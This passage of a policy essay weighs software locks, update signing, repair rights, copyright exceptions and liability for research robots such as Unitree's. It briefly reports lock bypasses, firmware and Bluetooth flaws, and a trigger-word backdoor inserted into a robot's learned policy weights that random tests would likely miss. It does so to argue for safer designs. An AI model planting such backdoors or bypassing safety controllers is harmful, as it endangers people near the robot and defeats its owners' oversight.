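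Unitree's Go1 robot dog required low-level commands to carry an encrypted check value. In 2023 hackers bypassed this check and announced in *Low Level hacked support for non EDU Unitree go1 dogs* that the "artificial pay for play limitation" was gone. Hackaday covered their free toolkit in *Robodog Goes Free Thanks To Unofficial SDK* (2023), where one of the hackers later commented that the Go2 Air and Pro could now run EDU commands too.

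An update can remove such access. *Current State*, a laboratory's notes on its Unitree G1, records that firmware 1.4.5 closed the unofficial route. The robot was also stuck in standby. It had to be activated through Unitree's app or remote control, and the connection to the app kept failing.

If the version numbers are comparable, firmware 1.4.5 shut out owners who relied on a published tool but could apparently still be breached by a skilled attacker within Bluetooth range, since UniBLEed affected the education version up to 1.5.2.

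Unitree's update files have a similar weakness. NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), an entry in the American vulnerability database, reports that Unitree encrypts its firmware, but an attacker can obtain the key material and alter an update so that the robot still trusts it. In February 2026 there was no publicly known way to do this without the owner noticing. A sound signature check would have blocked altered updates, and owners could inspect the software more easily without the encryption.

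A robot with developer access can still be partly closed. The University of Southampton's *ROS Control* describes a Unitree Go2 robot with an added Nvidia Jetson computer. Users can control the robot with their own ROS 2 programs, but Unitree has locked the robot's internal computer. This access is enough for research on navigation, but not for research that requires changing the internal software.

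Nobody knows how many projects such locks prevent, because a laboratory that drops an idea or buys a different robot leaves no record of it.

### Retraining under update restrictions

A robot that learns needs new software far more often than an ordinary one. Its behaviour comes from a policy, here a neural network that turns sensor readings into actions. Training changes the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output. A laboratory may retrain a policy every night on that day's data.

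If every new set of weights counts as a safety-critical release and needs three days of tests and approval, one round of training and trying out the result takes four days instead of one. A project of 20 rounds, each building on the last, then takes 80 days instead of 20. The robot may also adapt too late to changes around it. If it snows on Monday and the laboratory retrains the policy that night, the robot can't use the new policy until Friday, when the snow may have melted.

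Exempting weights from approval removes the delay but leaves a way around the restriction. Anyone who can replace the weights can change how the robot moves without altering a signed program. They can also add a backdoor, as the Binghamton team did with its trigger words.

A compromise is to approve the system around the weights once and let the weights change within it. The approved part would include the program that loads the weights, a file format that can't carry code, and motion limits enforced by a separate safety controller. The laboratory would sign each new set of weights with its own key, so that an outsider couldn't supply one. American regulators similarly let makers of medical devices get a described range of changes to an AI model approved in advance. European law also gives robot makers a reason to describe retraining in advance, because a change the maker foresaw and planned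 is not a substantial modification.

Automatic tests could replace part of the approval. If a new walking policy completes 1,000 simulated one-minute walks without a fall, its true fall rate is probably below 0.3 per cent per walk (at 95 per cent confidence). But a robot that walks 8 hours a day could still fall more than once a day at that rate. Showing that it falls less than once in 30 days would take about 43,000 walks without a fall. Many simulators in parallel could do that overnight, whereas one real robot would need 720 hours. Random tests would also almost certainly miss a backdoor.

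The three-day delay in this example is an assumption. Measuring the actual delay would require running the same project with and without approval, which nobody appears to have done.

### Repair and withdrawn services

Restrictions on repair can leave robot owners dependent on the maker. In *Robot Teardown*, a 2021 study for the security conference Black Hat, Mayoral-Vilches, Glera-Picón and colleagues took apart two arms from Universal Robots and a mobile robot from its sister company MiR. They report that both companies supply repair parts only to certified firms.

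The UR3 arm and its successor, the UR3e, had compatible power and data lines between arm and controller, but their plugs had different shapes, so an owner with a broken UR3 controller couldn't connect a UR3e controller without an adapter. The team made two adapters from standard parts for less than 20 euros in total, which let them connect either arm to either controller.

The team called the new plug planned obsolescence, a design choice meant to push owners into buying new equipment. The adapters show that the new plug was electrically unnecessary, but they don't show why Universal Robots changed it. The newer model also has a force sensor and different safety electronics, so compatible wiring doesn't prove that combining parts from the two models is safe around people. The team did not report any software lock that rejects unapproved parts.

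Such repairs can weaken containment. Another of the team's adapters replaced the controller with a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, which made the arm perform simple movements by replaying recorded commands. The team discouraged using it in production because it had no safety functions. Anyone with access to the arm's wiring could bypass the controller's limits in the same way.

Owners depend even more on a robot's maker when the robot needs the maker's servers to work. The American company Embodied sold Moxie, a companion robot for children that held conversations through an AI model in the cloud. In December 2024 the company ran out of money and told owners that their robots would soon stop working. It then released a final update that let owners connect their robots to servers they ran themselves. A robot that stayed switched off until Embodied's servers closed would presumably have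 missed that update.

Vorwerk closed its robot vacuum subsidiary, Neato, in 2023 and promised to keep the cloud service running for at least five years, but ended it in late 2025. Owners can still start the vacuums by pressing the button but can no longer control them through the app.

An abandoned robot also stops getting security fixes, and the support period in the Cyber Resilience Act is of little use once the maker no longer exists. A maker could leave the means to unlock its robots with a third party, who would release it if the company closes. Unlocking each robot should require someone to be physically present, because an attacker could also use a code that works remotely.

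### Outside security testing

The teardown also shows that outsiders can help find security flaws. Over two years, the team found more than 100 in the three robots, and 17 of them received new CVE numbers. Add-on programs for the Universal Robots arms ran with unlimited permissions, and the arms installed them without checking their integrity. A default password on the MiR robot allowed an attacker to disable safety features in its safety controller.

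The team reduced the danger on the MiR robot by putting an ordinary firewall between its main computer and safety controller, without changing the firmware. Other owners could do the same without waiting for MiR. Five of the seven researchers worked for security companies, but others can check the flaws using the published records.

People who unlock robots sometimes also find their security flaws. Andreas Makris, known online as Bin4ry, released the free Go1 toolkit and later helped find UniPwn. If Unitree had managed to lock such people out, its customers might have learned about the shared Bluetooth keys much later, or only after an attack.

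Rewards from makers may not cover the cost of access. Unitree paid $5,000 for the UniBLEed flaws, about a third of the price of a Go2 EDU.

Counting published flaws can't measure how many are missed when restrictions reduce testing, because a low count may only mean that few people tested the robot. A fairer test would give equally skilled teams the same amount of time, some with a locked copy of a robot and others with an unlocked copy, and compare the flaws they find.

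### American copyright exceptions and repair rights

In the United States, section 1201 of the Copyright Act generally forbids people to bypass a technical lock on software, even on a robot they own. Every three years the Librarian of Congress grants temporary exceptions, and the current ones run from 28 October 2024 to October 2027.

One exception allows good-faith security research on any lawfully acquired device or machine, including robots. Researchers must work in a setting designed to avoid harming people and use the results mainly to improve security or safety. Attacking a G1 would probably qualify in a closed laboratory but probably not on a crowded pavement. The exception also covers correcting a flaw, so it may protect owners who hack their Unitree robots to secure them, as Mayoral-Vilches advised in comments to IEEE Spectrum.

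The exceptions for repair are narrower. One covers devices designed mainly for consumers, such as robot vacuums, but it defines repair as restoring a device to its original specifications, which excludes turning a Go2 Pro into a developer edition. In 2024 repair advocates asked for an exception for commercial and industrial equipment, but the Librarian granted it only for food-preparation machines in shops and restaurants. No repair exception therefore covers a factory that bypasses a software lock to repair its own robot arm. The UR3 adapters don't need an exception because a plug isn't a software lock.

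These exceptions allow an owner or researcher to bypass a lock, but generally not to distribute tools for it. A university with skilled staff can make its own tools, but a smaller one may have no lawful way to get them. A permanent provision for making programs work together may allow some of these tools to be distributed.

Copyright exceptions also don't oblige a maker to supply parts, manuals or keys. That requires a repair law, such as the one Massachusetts passed for cars in 2012. The European Union's repair directive has applied since 31 July 2026, but industrial robots are not on its list of products, which includes washing machines and phones.

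### Calo's case for limited immunity

Calo (2011) argued in *Open Robotics* that American liability law gives manufacturers a reason to build closed robots, which have a set function, run only proprietary software and can't be physically altered by their owners. Open robots have no set function, accept third-party software and have a modular design. Calo expected them to improve faster, as personal computers did when anyone could write programs for them.

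Calo's argument depends on a difference between computers and robots. If a program crashes and destroys a student's term paper, American courts usually limit the claim to the terms of the sale, because the loss is purely economic. That limit doesn't apply to physical injury, which a robot can cause. The maker of an open robot would also find it hard to argue that the owner misused it, because it has no set use, or modified it, because it is made to be modified. He feared that investors would avoid open robots or back only those with limited functions.

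He proposed that Congress protect makers of open robots from lawsuits over how owners use the robots, what third-party software they run, and how they modify the hardware. If third-party yard-work software made a robot break a neighbour's fence, neither the owner nor the neighbour could sue the robot's maker. The maker would still be liable if its own software caused the damage on an unmodified robot, or if the injured person could show that the problem was clearly related to the robot's design. Software developers would get no immunity.

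Calo modeled his proposed immunity on the American laws that protect websites from liability for what users post and gun makers from liability for what people do with guns. He rejected blanket immunity because it would remove an incentive to make robots safe, and suggested reviewing the protection once personal robots were common.

The main objection is that injured third parties may struggle to get compensation. A neighbour hurt by a robot never chose it or accepted its risks, but would have to prove a design fault without access to its software or logs. Without that proof, the neighbour could claim only from the software's developer, who may be hard to identify, or from the owner, who may have little money. Calo recognised that owners often couldn't pay and suggested insurance priced by what the robot can do and how its owner uses it. He also saw that an owner might insure a harmless robot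 and add a dangerous part later.

An attack would make it even harder to assign blame. Suppose a student installs a new walking program, and a stranger then uses a flaw in the maker's Bluetooth software to drive the robot into somebody. The maker could blame the student's program, and the victim would have to show that it wasn't the cause. A fairer immunity rule would cover only makers that provide basic protections, such as separate keys and independent motion limits, and would guarantee victims compensation from an insurance fund.

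In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, which is about AI models rather than robots, Choi rejects the idea that openness should bring any immunity from liability. He traces that idea to a discredited theory that charities should not have to pay for the harm they do. Diana Cooper proposed a licence that would divide liability between makers and users and ban certain uses, such as weapons. According to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), she acknowledged that the licence would not stop people from doing what it forbids. The licence also could not bind a neighbour who never agreed to it.

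Calo was making a prediction, and when he wrote, no court had yet decided a case about an open robot that injured someone. Unitree's editions suggest a commercial motive for locks instead. A maker that mainly feared lawsuits over outside programs would probably not charge extra for the ability to run them, although it may see universities as safer customers than hobbyists.

### Four policies for one university robot

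Suppose a university wants to use a four-legged robot for research on walking. The safety controller and the rest of the hardware are the same in each case, and only the rule for accepting software differs.

| Policy | Possible research | What an attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| Locked | How the robot behaves, how people react to it, data from added sensors | Exploit flaws in the maker's software, which the university can't repair; use a stolen maker's key |
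| Manufacturer-approved programs | Navigation and tasks that use permitted functions; a new walking controller only if the maker agrees | Exploit the maker's flaws or stolen key; get a harmful program through the review |
| Keys enrolled by the owner | New walking controllers and daily retraining | Exploit flaws in the maker's or university's software; use a key stolen from either |
| Fully open | The same, without signing anything | Use any flaw that allows changes to the robot's files to install software that survives a restart |

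Requiring the maker's approval works well for a finished program but badly for one that changes every day. Approval also can't guarantee good behaviour. For example, the Labrador app that Finnicum and King imagined could pass a review and still misuse its permissions.

With enrolled keys, the university adds its own public key to the robot, as owners of many personal computers can do for secure boot. The robot then accepts software signed by either the maker or the university, so the university's private key becomes another key that someone could steal. Suppose 500 universities own 20 robots each, and each university has a 5 per cent chance per year of having its key stolen. Thefts would then expose an average of 500 robots a year, in groups of 20. If the maker's key has a 1 per cent chance per year of being stolen, the average is 100 robots a year, but a single theft exposes all 10,000.

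Enrolled keys therefore make small incidents more common, and they do not prevent the largest one unless the university also removes the maker's key. The university would then have to check and sign the maker's security updates itself, and robots would stay vulnerable whenever it fell behind.

Enrolled keys are still the best choice for this university, because they allow nearly everything that a fully open robot does and signing takes seconds. A household that will never write a robot program has little use for the option, and a fraudster could talk the owner into using it, so it should be off by default.

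### Developer modes, test areas and simulation

Chromebooks, laptops that run Google's operating system, show how an owner can unlock a device without making remote attacks easy. Switching on developer mode requires someone at the keyboard and erases the user's local data, and the laptop then displays a warning at every start. A robot could have a switch inside its casing instead. At 10 minutes per robot, a technician would need about 8 hours to unlock 50 robots. This would be needed only once, because the laboratory could then install new software versions over its network.

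The same switch could lower the limits on speed and force. If it is wired directly to the safety controller, an attacker with root access can't restore the higher limits through software. The lower limits would make some research impossible, such as experiments on running. A force limit that is safe for a robot arm could also make a legged robot fall, because it needs enough force to keep its balance.

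An isolated test area can restore some of that freedom. The area could be fenced, with a gate switch wired to the safety controller so that the robot can run at full speed only while the gate is closed. A harness could catch the robot if it falls. A separate wireless network would keep harmful software from reaching the rest of the campus, provided the robot's Bluetooth is off or can't reach robots outside. But the robot can't learn to deal with crowds or wet kerbs if the test area has neither.

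Simulation is the cheapest option and puts nobody at risk, but it can't replace tests on a real robot. With the same setting, the urban robot that Jäger and colleagues tested stayed within its limit in simulation but exceeded it in reality. A laboratory can use simulation to reject bad policies early and keep its limited time in the test area for the promising ones.

A developer mode should also work without the maker's servers or app. Otherwise, owners would lose it when the company closes, just when they need it to repair the robot themselves.
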